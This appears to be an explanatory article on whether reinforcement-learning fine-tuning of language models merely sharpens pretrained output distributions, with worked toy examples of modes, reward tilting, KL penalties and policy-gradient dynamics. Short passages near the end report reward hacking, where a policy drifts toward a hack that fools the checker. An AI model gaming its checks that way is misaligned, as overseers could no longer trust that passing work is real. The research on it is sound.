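# Does reinforcement learning fine-tuning sharpen pretrained distributions without changing their local optima?

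## The claim, and what a local optimum of a language model is

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. Later training stages, called post-training, turn it into a system that follows instructions or solves problems. In one of these stages, reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces answers, some procedure scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable.

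Researchers disagree about how much RL fine-tuning changes a pretrained model. A pretrained model gives some probability to every possible answer. The answers that are more probable than everything close to them are the local optima, or peaks, of the model's distribution. Some researchers think RL fine-tuning only sharpens this distribution, making the peaks taller without moving, removing or adding any. If they are right, RL can make a model more reliable at what it already does, but it cannot add a missing behaviour and may not fully remove an existing one. Whether they are right depends heavily on how one defines an answer, closeness and a peak.

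### From next tokens to whole answers

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, the network computes one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. RL researchers call the model a policy, written π, when they treat it as a rule that gives each possible output a probability, given a prompt. The probability of a whole answer y, made of the tokens y₁ to y_T, is a product:

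π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Programmers usually add the logarithms of the token probabilities rather than multiply the probabilities themselves, as Lambert does in *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training. Either way, long answers have tiny probabilities. A 500-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.9 has a probability of about 10⁻²³.

Softmax never returns exactly zero, so every answer is possible unless the sampling settings rule some out. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a study central to the current debate, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled answers at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. The temperature raises each token probability to the power 1/0.6 and rescales, which favours likely tokens. Top-p then keeps only the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability.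 As a result, some answers have probability zero, and the distribution is mildly sharpened before any RL.

### One round of training

Most RL for language models uses policy gradients, a family of methods that sample outputs, score them, and raise or lower their probability according to the score. REINFORCE is one of the earliest of these methods. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, give its update in a form that, for a single prompt and N sampled answers, comes to

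∇J ≈ (1/N) Σ (rᵢ − b) ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

where J is the average reward, rᵢ is the reward of answer yᵢ, and b is a baseline that reduces noise.

Suppose the current model writes eight answers to a mathematics problem, and two of them are right. Right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, so the average reward is 0.25. Subtracting that average gives each right answer an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to make the two right answers more probable and the six wrong ones less so. RLOO ("REINFORCE leave-one-out") compares each answer with the average of the other seven, which only multiplies every advantage by 8/7. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which here gives about +1.73 and −0.58. According to Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a mathematical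 study by an AI safety research group, GRPO and RLOO coincide without that division and with a single update per batch of samples.

In all these variants, the training signal comes only from answers the model has just generated. If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. The update also changes weights shared by all answers, so raising the probability of one answer changes the probabilities of many unsampled answers.

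In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a second network, the reward model, to predict which of two answers people prefer, and use its output as the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer, for example by comparing the final number with a known solution or by running tests on code. Lambert points out that the loop is otherwise the same. In practice, RLHF normally includes a KL penalty, a term with weight β that penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model, but developers of reasoning models have often dropped it.

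### What counts as a mode

A mode is an output more probable than every other output in its neighbourhood, which is the set of outputs we count as close to it. The choice of neighbourhood is obvious for points on a line but not for texts, and different choices give different modes.

A very small model is enough to see this. Let every answer consist of two tokens. The first token is A, with probability 0.6, or B, with probability 0.4. After A, the second token is 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. After B, the probabilities are 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05. Multiplication gives the probabilities of the six possible answers:

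| First token | Second token 1 | Second token 2 | Second token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.02 |

Two answers are neighbours if they differ by one token. A1 is more probable than its neighbours A2, A3 and B1, and B2 is more probable than its neighbours B1, B3 and A2, so the model has two modes.

Another option is to look only at the top-1 token at each position, the one with the highest probability given the earlier tokens. The top-1 first token is A, and the top-1 token after A is 1. Greedy decoding, which always takes the top-1 token, therefore produces A1, even though B2 is the most probable answer.

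One can also group answers by final result or strategy. If all the A answers end in 12 and all the B answers in 15, then 12 has a total probability of 0.60 and 15 has 0.40. With only two results to compare, 12 is the only mode.

The choice also affects what one would report after training. If we square all six probabilities and rescale them to sum to one, we get a small case of the power distribution, which raises the starting probabilities of whole outputs to a power above 1. This is pure sharpening, because the order of the six answers doesn't change. But B2 gains so much that the B answers now hold about 52% of the probability. The top-1 first token changes from A to B, and the leading result changes from 12 to 15. A researcher who compared first tokens or final results would therefore correctly report that the mode had moved, while one who compared whole answers would also be correct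 to report that every mode had stayed in place.

Researchers have to compromise when studying real models. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 500-token answer has about 50 million neighbours one token away. That is too many to check routinely, and a large share of them are misspellings or trivial rewordings. Comparing top-1 tokens takes little compute but is weak evidence about whole answers. Grouping answers by final result is closer to what users care about, but it doesn't separate sound reasoning from lucky guesses.

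### Modes of the outputs and optima of the objective

"Local optimum" has another meaning in machine learning, and the two are easy to confuse. RL training adjusts the weights to maximise J, the average reward. A local optimum of J is a setting of the weights from which no small change increases J. A mode belongs to a single distribution at a single setting of the weights, and its definition does not involve rewards.

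Modes of a model's outputs and local optima of its training objective can exist without each other. Geodesic studied a softmax policy over three possible actions and found that, if training follows the exact gradient in continuous time, it always eventually converges on the highest-reward action. The objective in that model therefore contains no trap, however the policy's initial probability is spread. Training can also stall without being at an optimum of anything. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the expected gradient for a prompt vanishes when the rewards of the model's answers hardly vary, even if the average reward is far below the best possible. This typically happens on problems that the model almost always fails. Such a stall may well help old modes to survive, because a model that receives no update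 keeps its distribution. But the claim about sharpening concerns modes of the outputs, and a stall in training does not establish that a mode exists or has stayed in place.

### Three readings of the claim

People use the claim that RL "only sharpens" in at least three senses, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

On the strict reading, RL doesn't change the ranking of outputs, so an answer that was more probable than another before RL is still more probable afterwards. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) describes a training procedure built on this idea. The reward is the starting model's log-probability for the answer, with no KL penalty, and the optimal policy writes the answers that are most probable under the starting model. This procedure uses no information about which answers are correct. Ordinary RL does, which is a reason to doubt the strict reading. If a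 checker accepts 12 and rejects 15 in the example above, we would expect A1 to become more probable than B2. Reward tilting, which multiplies each starting probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales, has this effect once β is small enough.

On the middle reading, training moves probability between existing modes but creates no new ones. Suppose training brings A1 to 0.50 and B2 down to 0.28, with 0.10 each for A2 and A3 and 0.01 each for B1 and B3. The ranking has changed, so the strict reading is false, but A1 and B2 are still the only modes under one-token edits. The middle reading also allows an old mode to shrink until it is no longer a mode. It does not allow A2 to rise above A1, A3 and B2, because A2 was not a mode before training.

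On the weak reading, the fine-tuned model reaches only answers that the starting model already sampled at a realistic rate. The rise of A2 would not contradict this, since the starting model produced A2 in 18% of its answers. The qualifier "at a realistic rate" is essential because, as Yue and colleagues concede, even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. They treat 128 or 1,024 samples as realistic. An answer with probability 0.003 has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 1,024 samples, while an answer with probability one in a million has about a 0.1% chance. The rate also affects learning. For a simplified class of sequence models, *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* proves that a form of policy gradient can make a correct response almost certain, but the number of scored samples it needs grows in inverse proportion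 to the response's starting probability.

Not every reading implies the next, although their names suggest it. An unchanged ranking guarantees unchanged modes if the neighbourhood consists of single outputs, but it does not guarantee the weak reading. The most probable 500-token answer may have a probability of 10⁻²³ and never appear in practice, and sharpening alone could make the model give it every time. For long answers, the weak reading therefore makes sense only for groups of outputs, such as all the correct solutions to a problem, which are what sampling studies count.

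### Where the claim came from

Much of the vocabulary goes back to Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a November 2022 post discussed at length on the forum LessWrong. It compared text-davinci-002, an instruction-following model from OpenAI, with davinci, which was only pretrained. Asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same evasive reply each time, often with more than 99% probability on a single token. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly with a slight lean towards 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97, and its ranking of the numbers looked unrelated to davinci's. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text soon became incoherent. The post therefore rejected the idea that fine-tuning had merely lowered the temperature. A commenter was less convinced and made a guess close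 to the sharpening claim, that fine-tuned models mostly learn to stick to the answer they would have given at temperature zero, much as if all the logits had been scaled up.

The post wrongly blamed RLHF. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* explains that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. The examples were demonstrations written by people and model outputs that raters had given the top mark. Those outputs came mostly from earlier fine-tuned models whose training OpenAI did not specify, so RLHF may still have had an indirect influence. A later post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, found that the effect was stronger in text-davinci-002 than in RLHF models, and that RLHF models sometimes gave more varied outputs than pretrained ones. The random-number result therefore appears to show fine-tuning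 reordering outputs, but it is not evidence about RL. It may not even compare a model with its own starting point, because the original poster suspected that text-davinci-002 was built from a different model than davinci.

The argument returned in 2025 with RLVR, which had produced large gains in mathematics and programming. Yue and colleagues concluded that the reasoning paths of RLVR-trained models already exist in the output distribution of the models they started from. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) reached a similar view, though it also recorded some expansion, which the losses outweighed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) states the claim more strongly. It calls the matter "a live argument in the field" but then concludes "RL sharpens. It does not expand", based on 30 problems and one trained model. All three works rely mainly on results from repeated sampling, which bear on the weak reading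 but hardly at all on the strict and middle readings.

Many experiments on "pretrained distributions" do not start from a purely pretrained model. In the study by Yue and colleagues, the main mathematics runs start from base models such as Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B. The programming runs start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is already instruction-tuned, and from a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained to imitate that stronger reasoning model's outputs. They start from these models because RL applied directly to a base model tends to be unstable and less effective on such tasks. But instruction tuning and distillation can also shift modes, so an experiment that begins after them can only show what RL does to the resulting modes.

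## Theory of the end point: which modes survive when the objective is fully optimised

Suppose training fully optimises the objective and the network can represent any distribution over answers. The final distribution then depends only on the starting model and the objective, so we can calculate its modes. Real training meets neither condition exactly, but the calculation shows whether a shift in a mode results from the objective or from a fault in training.

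### Sharpening whole answers and sharpening tokens

The power distribution is proportional to π₀(y)^α, where π₀ is the starting model and α is greater than 1. It preserves the order of individual answers, and therefore their modes, and only increases the ratios between their probabilities. With α = 2, an answer that is initially three times as probable as another becomes nine times as probable. As α grows, the probability concentrates on the most probable answer.

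Lowering the sampling temperature is a different operation, and *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) calls equating the two "a common misconception". A temperature of 1/α applies the power α to the next-token probabilities at each step separately. The most likely token at each step stays the most likely, but the calculation ignores the tokens that follow.

Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. Three equally likely endings follow A and only one follows B, so the complete answers have probabilities 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The power distribution with exponent 2 squares these, giving a total of 0.12 for the A answers and 0.16 for the B answer, so B's probability rises to 0.57 after rescaling. Sampling at temperature 0.5 squares the first-token probabilities instead, giving 0.36 and 0.16, so B's probability falls to 0.31. The results differ because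 the power distribution sums the squared probabilities of the answers that follow each first token, while temperature squares their sum.

The power distribution keeps the order of the answers but changes the most likely first token from A to B. Temperature keeps A as the most likely first token. At α = 2, temperature also leaves the B answer more likely than each single A answer, by 0.31 to 0.23, but once α passes about 2.7, every A answer becomes more likely than the B answer. If the ending after B is also one of the three after A, the B answer differs from one of the A answers only in its first token, so it stops being a mode when α passes that threshold.

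Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, derived the exact size of the gap. To get from the odds of A against B under temperature to the odds under the power distribution, one multiplies by

exp((1 − α)(H_α(A) − H_α(B)))

where H_α is the Rényi entropy of order α, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible continuations. Three equal endings have an entropy of log 3 and a single ending has zero. With α = 2 the factor is 1/3, which turns odds of 2.25 to 1 in favour of A into 0.75 to 1. The effect can also go the other way. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) uses the same first-token probabilities, but there the likelier token has one dominant continuation and the other splits evenly between two. Temperature again gives the less likely token 0.31, while the power distribution gives it only 0.21.

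In a later paper also titled *Reasoning with Sampling*, Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) proved that the power distribution and the distribution from temperature sampling can be almost disjoint, even for two-token answers. In their construction, the less likely first token leads to a single ending, while the more likely one spreads its probability over many endings. For example, suppose α = 2, the less likely token has probability 1/11, and the other has probability 10/11, divided evenly among 10,000 endings. The power distribution then puts 99% of its probability on the less likely token, while temperature sampling puts 1% on it.

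Whole-answer sharpening can change the top-1 tokens, so if they stayed the same after RL, that would fit token-level sharpening better. Whole-answer sharpening is also hard to carry out because exact sampling requires a sum over all possible answers. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) reports that practical samplers do not match the target distribution at realistic compute budgets.

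### The condition for a mode to survive

Neither kind of sharpening uses a reward. RL with a KL penalty does, and its objective for one prompt is

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π₀)

where E is the average over the policy's own answers, and KL(π‖π₀) is the average of log π(y) − log π₀(y) over those same answers. The reference model in the penalty is normally the starting model, so π₀ stands for both here.

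The optimum follows from a short, standard argument, which Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, sets out. Define the tilted distribution π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for r(y) and substituting it into the objective gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The optimal policy is therefore π\*, the reward-tilted distribution.

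If we compare two answers under π\*, Z cancels. This gives the formula on which GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, base their analysis:

log π\*(y) − log π\*(z) = log π₀(y) − log π₀(z) + (r(y) − r(z))/β

An answer y is a mode if this difference is positive for every neighbour z. After full optimisation, then, y is a mode exactly when, for every neighbour z,

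log π₀(y) − log π₀(z) > (r(z) − r(y))/β

The left side is the head start of y in the starting model, and the right side is its neighbour's reward advantage divided by β. When the two rewards are equal, the right side is zero and the starting order stands. When the neighbour has a higher reward, y needs a large enough head start to remain ahead. With a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.5, y must start out at least 7.4 times as probable as the neighbour. GX-Chen and colleagues consider a reward gap of only 0.1 with β = 0.001, a value they describe as commonly used, and the required factor rises to about 10⁴³. At such settings, an old mode with a slightly better neighbour is unlikely to survive unless that neighbour was extremely improbable in the starting model.

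The formula also gives the β at which two answers become equally likely. In one of the paper's simulations, two high-reward answers had starting log-probabilities of about −4.05 and −5.95, and rewards of 0.75 and 1.0. They should be equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. The computed optimum did switch from favouring the first answer to favouring the second between β = 0.15 and 0.10.

The power distribution is a special case of tilting. Tomihari and Sato show that if the reward is the starting model's own log-probability for the answer, the optimum is the power distribution with α = 1 + 1/β. A mode's less probable neighbours then never have a higher reward than the mode itself, so every mode remains a local optimum. The procedure in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, which uses this reward without a KL penalty, corresponds to an infinite α. The strict reading of the sharpening claim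 therefore holds at the optimum when the reward ranks answers in the same order as the starting model.

### Equal concentration, different modes

In this example, a prompt has four possible answers. W1 and W2 are wrong and earn a reward of 0, and C1 and C2 are correct and earn a reward of 1. The table compares the power distribution at α = 2 with tilting at β = 0.5, which multiplies the weight of each correct answer by e², or about 7.39, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

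| Answer | Starting model | Power distribution, α = 2 | Reward tilting, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 (wrong) | 0.50 | 0.685 | 0.155 |
| C1 (correct) | 0.30 | 0.247 | 0.685 |
| W2 (wrong) | 0.15 | 0.062 | 0.046 |
| C2 (correct) | 0.05 | 0.007 | 0.114 |

Both transformations put 0.685 on their top answer, so that figure alone cannot distinguish them. But the power distribution strengthens a wrong answer, reducing the chance of a correct answer from 0.35 to 0.25, while tilting strengthens a correct one and raises that chance to 0.80. Sharpening improves accuracy only where the model already tends to give correct answers higher probability, a condition that Tomihari and Sato express as a positive covariance between the true reward and the log-probability.

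If all four answers count as neighbours, tilting moves the only mode from W1 to C1. Suppose instead that only answers one token apart count as neighbours, and that the only such pairs are W1 with C1 and W2 with C2. This could happen if the model has learned two solution methods and usually makes an error at the end of each. Tilting then moves the modes from W1 and W2 to C1 and C2. C1 becomes more probable than W1 once β is below 1.96, and C2 becomes more probable than W2 once β is below 0.91. C2 is a mode even though W1, a wrong answer by the other method, is still more probable.

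Real training might also produce a mixture of the two transformations. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) studies distributions that both raise the reference model's probabilities to a power and tilt them by reward. The power α then multiplies the left side of the survival condition, which makes it easier for the old modes to survive. Comparing correct answers with each other separates the two effects. C1 starts out six times as probable as C2, and tilting preserves that ratio, while the power distribution increases it to 36 to 1.

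### Conditioning on correctness

With a right-or-wrong reward, tilting raises the probability of every correct answer relative to the wrong ones by the same factor, which grows as β falls. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, and the two wrong answers in the example together keep less than 0.01% of the probability. C1 has 0.857 and C2 has 0.143, so their ratio is still 6 to 1. As β approaches zero, tilting becomes conditioning on correctness, which gives the same distribution as sampling from the starting model and discarding every wrong answer.

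Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, gave this its best-known interpretation. The starting model is the prior, exp(r/β) is treated as the evidence, and the tilted distribution is the posterior. If a chatbot must never curse, their example of a strict requirement, the posterior assigns zero probability to every text containing a curse and preserves the relative probabilities of all other texts. Dymetman adds that, of all distributions containing only correct answers, the starting model conditioned on correctness is the closest to the original model in KL divergence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) applies the Bayesian interpretation to both RLHF and RLVR, but cautions that practical algorithms such as GRPO only approximate the KL-regularised objective.

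A correct answer that was a mode before fine-tuning stays one at every β, because its probability relative to its correct neighbours is unchanged and its probability relative to its wrong neighbours rises. A correct answer that was not a mode becomes one at a small enough β if all its more probable neighbours were wrong. A wrong mode with a correct neighbour stops being a mode once β is small enough. A wrong mode surrounded only by wrong answers remains a mode at every positive β, because its order relative to its neighbours never changes, although its probability shrinks towards zero as β does.

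Because tilting can create modes, the middle reading of the claim fails at the optimum, as does the strict one. The weak reading does not follow either. If a prompt has only one correct answer and the starting model gives it a probability of one in a million, the optimum at β = 0.05 gives it more than 99%. Training that never samples that answer will not reach this optimum, but the limit comes from the training path rather than the objective.

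The relative probabilities of correct answers do stay fixed. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes RLVR in this idealised form as a filter. It shows that the odds between equally rewarded answers also stay fixed at every step of training if each update multiplies an answer's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. The paper studies reward hacking, where an answer passes the check without properly solving the task. Pure filtering leaves the share of such answers among accepted answers unchanged for each prompt, but it changes how much each prompt contributes to the total. In the paper's environment, this alone raised the pooled share by 0.057. Researchers testing whether RL has reordered correct answers should therefore compare them prompt by prompt.

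### Whether the objective specifies a collapsed target

Korbak and colleagues presented the KL penalty as the solution to mode collapse, since without it the optimal policy produces only the texts with the highest reward, however good the others are. But GX-Chen and colleagues (ICLR 2026) argue that even with the penalty, the optimal policy under common settings is collapsed, so a perfect optimiser would still lose diversity.

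They identify two causes. If rewards differ even slightly and β is small, the exponential in the tilting formula gives nearly all the probability to the best-rewarded answers. If rewards are equal, as among correct answers in RLVR, their relative probabilities don't change, so a correct answer that begins 15 times less probable than another stays that way at any β. The same holds if the penalty uses the forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference model's answers instead of the policy's and which many researchers expect to preserve variety. In the four-answer example at β = 0.5, forward KL gives C1 a probability of 0.63 and C2 0.11, with the same 6 to 1 odds and the same top answer.

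Papers use "mode collapse" in different senses. The conference abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* describes "target distributions whose mass concentrates on a single high-reward region". The paper's 2025 version called such targets unimodal, informally defining a distribution as multimodal if all high-reward samples have a high probability. A distribution can fail that test and still have many modes in the sense of local peaks. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), by contrast, states that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every action keeps a non-zero probability at the optimum. Both statements are correct under their own definitions, but the second definition counts an answer as preserved even if its probability is 10⁻⁴³, which is too low for any user to ever see it.

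The argument from equal rewards also explains less than the paper's title suggests. When rewards are equal, the target is exactly as lopsided among correct answers as the starting model was, so any extra lopsidedness in a trained model must have another cause. The paper's own experiment seems to show this. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, by its name a purely pretrained model, to output either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for each. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up producing only one number, in most cases 1, which the starting model favoured. The formula predicts that every run should keep the starting model's odds between 1 and 2. Any run that settled on 2 had therefore not reached the optimum, and the runs that settled on 1 probably overshot it, unless the starting odds were already extreme.

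One explanation, from Dymetman, is that a network usually cannot represent the conditioned starting model exactly, and when β is small the objective penalises leftover wrong answers much more heavily than a distorted balance among right ones. In his example, three of five possible answers are correct, and conditioning would give them probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. One candidate policy stays close to those proportions but is wrong 7% of the time. Another is wrong only 2% of the time but puts 0.88 on the third correct answer. Once β is below about 0.06, the objective favours the second policy. If the network could represent only these two policies, optimising the objective would change the leading correct answer, although the exact optimum would have kept it.

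*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes mode collapse to maximising average reward, and treats the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that the optimum produces outcomes in proportion to their reward. GX-Chen and colleagues keep the KL penalty and give extra reward to good answers that have low probability under the starting model. In the four-answer example, their correction would raise the reward of C2 from 1 to about 1.90, and C1 and C2 would then each have a probability of 0.44. In many of their corrected runs on the task with 1 and 2, the model learned to produce both numbers about equally often. So a developer who can estimate the starting probabilities has considerable control over which modes the optimum contains.

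All of these calculations except those for plain reward maximisation assume a KL penalty, which developers of reasoning models often leave out. Dymetman shows that without this penalty, a right-or-wrong reward has no unique optimum. A policy that always answers C1, one that always answers C2 and one that keeps the 6 to 1 odds all earn the maximum average reward of 1. The objective therefore rules out wrong answers, but which correct modes survive depends on the path training takes.

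## Theory of the path: how policy-gradient updates treat likely and unlikely answers

The training path matters even with a KL penalty, because real training stops well before the optimum. Most theory about this path uses a tabular model, in which each answer has its own logit that training can change without affecting the others. Real networks don't work like this, but the tabular model can be solved, and its predictions are clear enough to compare with experiments.

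### The update for a single answer

Write θ_a for the logit of answer a, r_a for its reward and J for the average reward, so that the advantage of a is A_a = r_a − J. Raising θ_a raises π_a and takes probability from every other answer in proportion to what it has. In symbols, the derivative of π_b with respect to θ_a is −π_a π_b when a and b differ, and π_a(1 − π_a) when they are the same. Weighting these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives

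dθ_a/dt = π_a r_a − π_a J = π_a A_a

Time here is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so with a learning rate of 0.01, one unit of time is 100 steps.

The logarithm of the odds between two answers is the difference between their logits. It therefore changes at the rate

d/dt log(π_a/π_b) = π_a A_a − π_b A_b

This log-odds equation is the central theorem of *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. It includes the answer's probability because policy-gradient training reinforces an answer only when the model produces it. An answer with a modest advantage that the model produces half the time is reinforced more than an excellent one it produces once in a thousand samples.

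The equation also applies to the choice of the next token at one position, if r_a is the average reward of the answers that continue from that token. That average changes as the model learns to write better continuations.

### Equally good answers drift apart

Two correct answers with the same reward have the same advantage A, so the log-odds between them change at the rate (π_a − π_b)A. As long as some answers are wrong, A is positive and the ratio of the likelier answer's probability to the other's grows. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) proved in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that the probability ratio between two top-reward outputs increases throughout training if it starts above one, and that the probability of every output with less than the top reward tends to zero. Geodesic gives a more elementary proof that the ratio grows and calls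 the pattern "rich-get-richer".

Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether the runner-up's probability also goes to zero. Their equations imply that it does in the tabular model. The logits change at rates π_a A_a, which add up to zero, so their sum stays constant. The logits of the inferior answers fall without limit, so at least one top logit must rise without limit. The paper's proof also shows that the difference in e^(−θ) between two equally rewarded answers stays constant. So e^(−θ) can shrink to zero only for the most likely top answer, which ends up with all the probability.

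The table uses the four-answer example from the previous section. It compares the model after about 15 units of exact policy-gradient training, when its accuracy is 93%, with the KL-penalised optimum that has the same accuracy.

| Answer | Starting model | Policy gradient, no penalty | KL-penalised optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 (correct) | 0.300 | 0.909 | 0.798 |
| C2 (correct) | 0.050 | 0.022 | 0.133 |
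| W1 (wrong) | 0.500 | 0.042 | 0.053 |
| W2 (wrong) | 0.150 | 0.028 | 0.016 |

The optimum keeps the odds between C1 and C2 at 6 to 1. The policy gradient has increased them to 41 to 1, and C2 is now less probable than before training, although it is correct. Among equally rewarded answers, then, plain policy gradient preserves their order and exaggerates the differences, as the sharpening claim describes.

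This result depends on how the algorithm measures the size of a step. A natural policy gradient measures it by the change in the distribution instead of the change in the logits. Each answer's logit then rises at a rate equal to its reward, and the log-odds between a and b change at the rate r_a − r_b. Barzdukas and colleagues point out that equally rewarded answers therefore keep their starting odds. After time t, the probability of each answer a is its starting probability times exp(r_a t), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. This is reward tilting with β = 1/t, so an exact natural gradient passes through every KL-penalised optimum, from weak tilting to strong.

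The abstract of *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse* says that log-odds evolve "linearly in their reward difference", which is true of the natural gradient but not of the paper's own equation. The paper also infers that ratios grow exponentially. When rewards are equal, the ratios grow more slowly than that, because the shared advantage shrinks as accuracy improves. In the example, the odds take about 15 time units to rise from 6 to 41 and another 52 to reach 140. The paper's claim about the direction of the drift is better supported, and that direction doesn't depend on poor exploration or noise.

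A KL penalty replaces r_a in the equations with r_a − β log(π_a/π₀(a)). Among answers with equal reward, one that has gained more relative to π₀ therefore has a lower effective reward and loses probability relative to the others, which moves the odds between them back toward their values under π₀. Training can still make these odds more extreme before the penalty corrects them, and a run that stops early may never reach that correction.

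### A better answer can lose ground at first

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The best has probability 0.02 and reward 1, a middling one has probability 0.48 and reward 0.8, and a wrong one has probability 0.50 and reward 0. The average reward is 0.404. The best answer has a larger advantage than the middling one, 0.596 against 0.396, but its logit rises at a rate of only 0.012, while the middling answer's rises at 0.190. The middling answer starts 24 times as probable as the best one, and this ratio increases.

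Solving the equations shows that the middling answer's lead over the best answer peaks at about 315 to 1 after roughly 450 time units, by which point the best answer's probability has fallen from 2% to 0.3%. The best answer then starts to catch up and draws level after about 1,800 units, or 180,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. The paper on expected return says that the starting values of π_a A_a determine which outcome wins. In this example they determine the early leader but not the eventual winner, since the middling answer starts with the larger value and still loses.

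The wrong answer causes the trouble. While it keeps some probability, it drags the average reward below 0.8, so the middling answer still has a positive advantage and, being very common, gets a strong push. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, give the condition for this. When the middling answer holds nearly all the probability, the best answer gains on it only if

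π_best/π_wrong ≥ (r_middling − r_wrong) / (2(r_best − r_middling))

With rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0 for the best, middling and worst answers, the best answer must be at least twice as probable as the worst. With the paper's rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, it must be at least four times as probable. Starting from probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94 for the same three answers, the paper's exact policy gradient first moved toward the middling answer, then took more than 7,000 iterations to move away from it.

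Under exact tabular training, once the best answer is at least as probable as a rival, it can't become less probable than that rival again. Its advantage is higher and its probability is at least as high, so its logit rises at least as fast. The most probable answer can therefore change to the best one, but not back. *Beyond Stationarity* (2023) uses the comparison of logits in a convergence proof.

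Geodesic applies the same kind of model to reward hacking. In its example, an honest attempt at a task succeeds 80% of the time, while a hack that fools the checker always succeeds. If hacking starts out rare, the policy learns the honest solution first and may appear to have converged, but more training moves it to the hack. So a mode that survives a training run isn't necessarily stable, especially if an alternative with slightly higher reward exists.

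### How long a bad mode lasts

With only two answers the escape time has an exact formula. Let a good answer with reward 1 have probability p, and a bad one with reward 0 have the rest. Their log-odds change at the rate 2p(1 − p), and the time for the good answer to rise from p to one half is

t = ½ [1/p − 1/(1 − p) + 2 log((1 − p)/p)]

For small p this is roughly 1/(2p), so an answer that starts out one-tenth as likely takes about ten times as long. The table compares this result with those for three other updates, all with exact gradients.

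| Starting probability | Policy gradient | Advantage divided by standard deviation | Natural gradient | Supervised training on the good answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 54 | 9.8 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| 0.001 | 506 | 32 | 6.9 | 4.0 |

The units depend on each method's learning rate, so the most useful comparison is how quickly each column grows as p shrinks. Policy-gradient times grow as 1/p. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, reduces this to 1/√p in the ideal case of a very large group. The last two columns grow only with the logarithm of 1/p.

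Razin and colleagues found the same difference between RL and supervised training. Let s be the standard deviation of the rewards. For linear models with a small learning rate, they proved that RL needs time at least on the order of 1/s² to make the correct answer the model's top choice, while supervised training needs at most on the order of log(1/s). For a right-or-wrong reward, s² is p(1 − p), so 1/s² is close to 1/p when p is small. Their vanishing-gradient theorem covers any network with a softmax output. It bounds the size of the gradient for a prompt by s^(2/3) times a constant that depends on the answer's length and the network's sensitivity to its weights. The bound is loose in the two-answer model, where the gradient shrinks in proportion to p, but it shows that the slowdown isn't limited to tabular policies.

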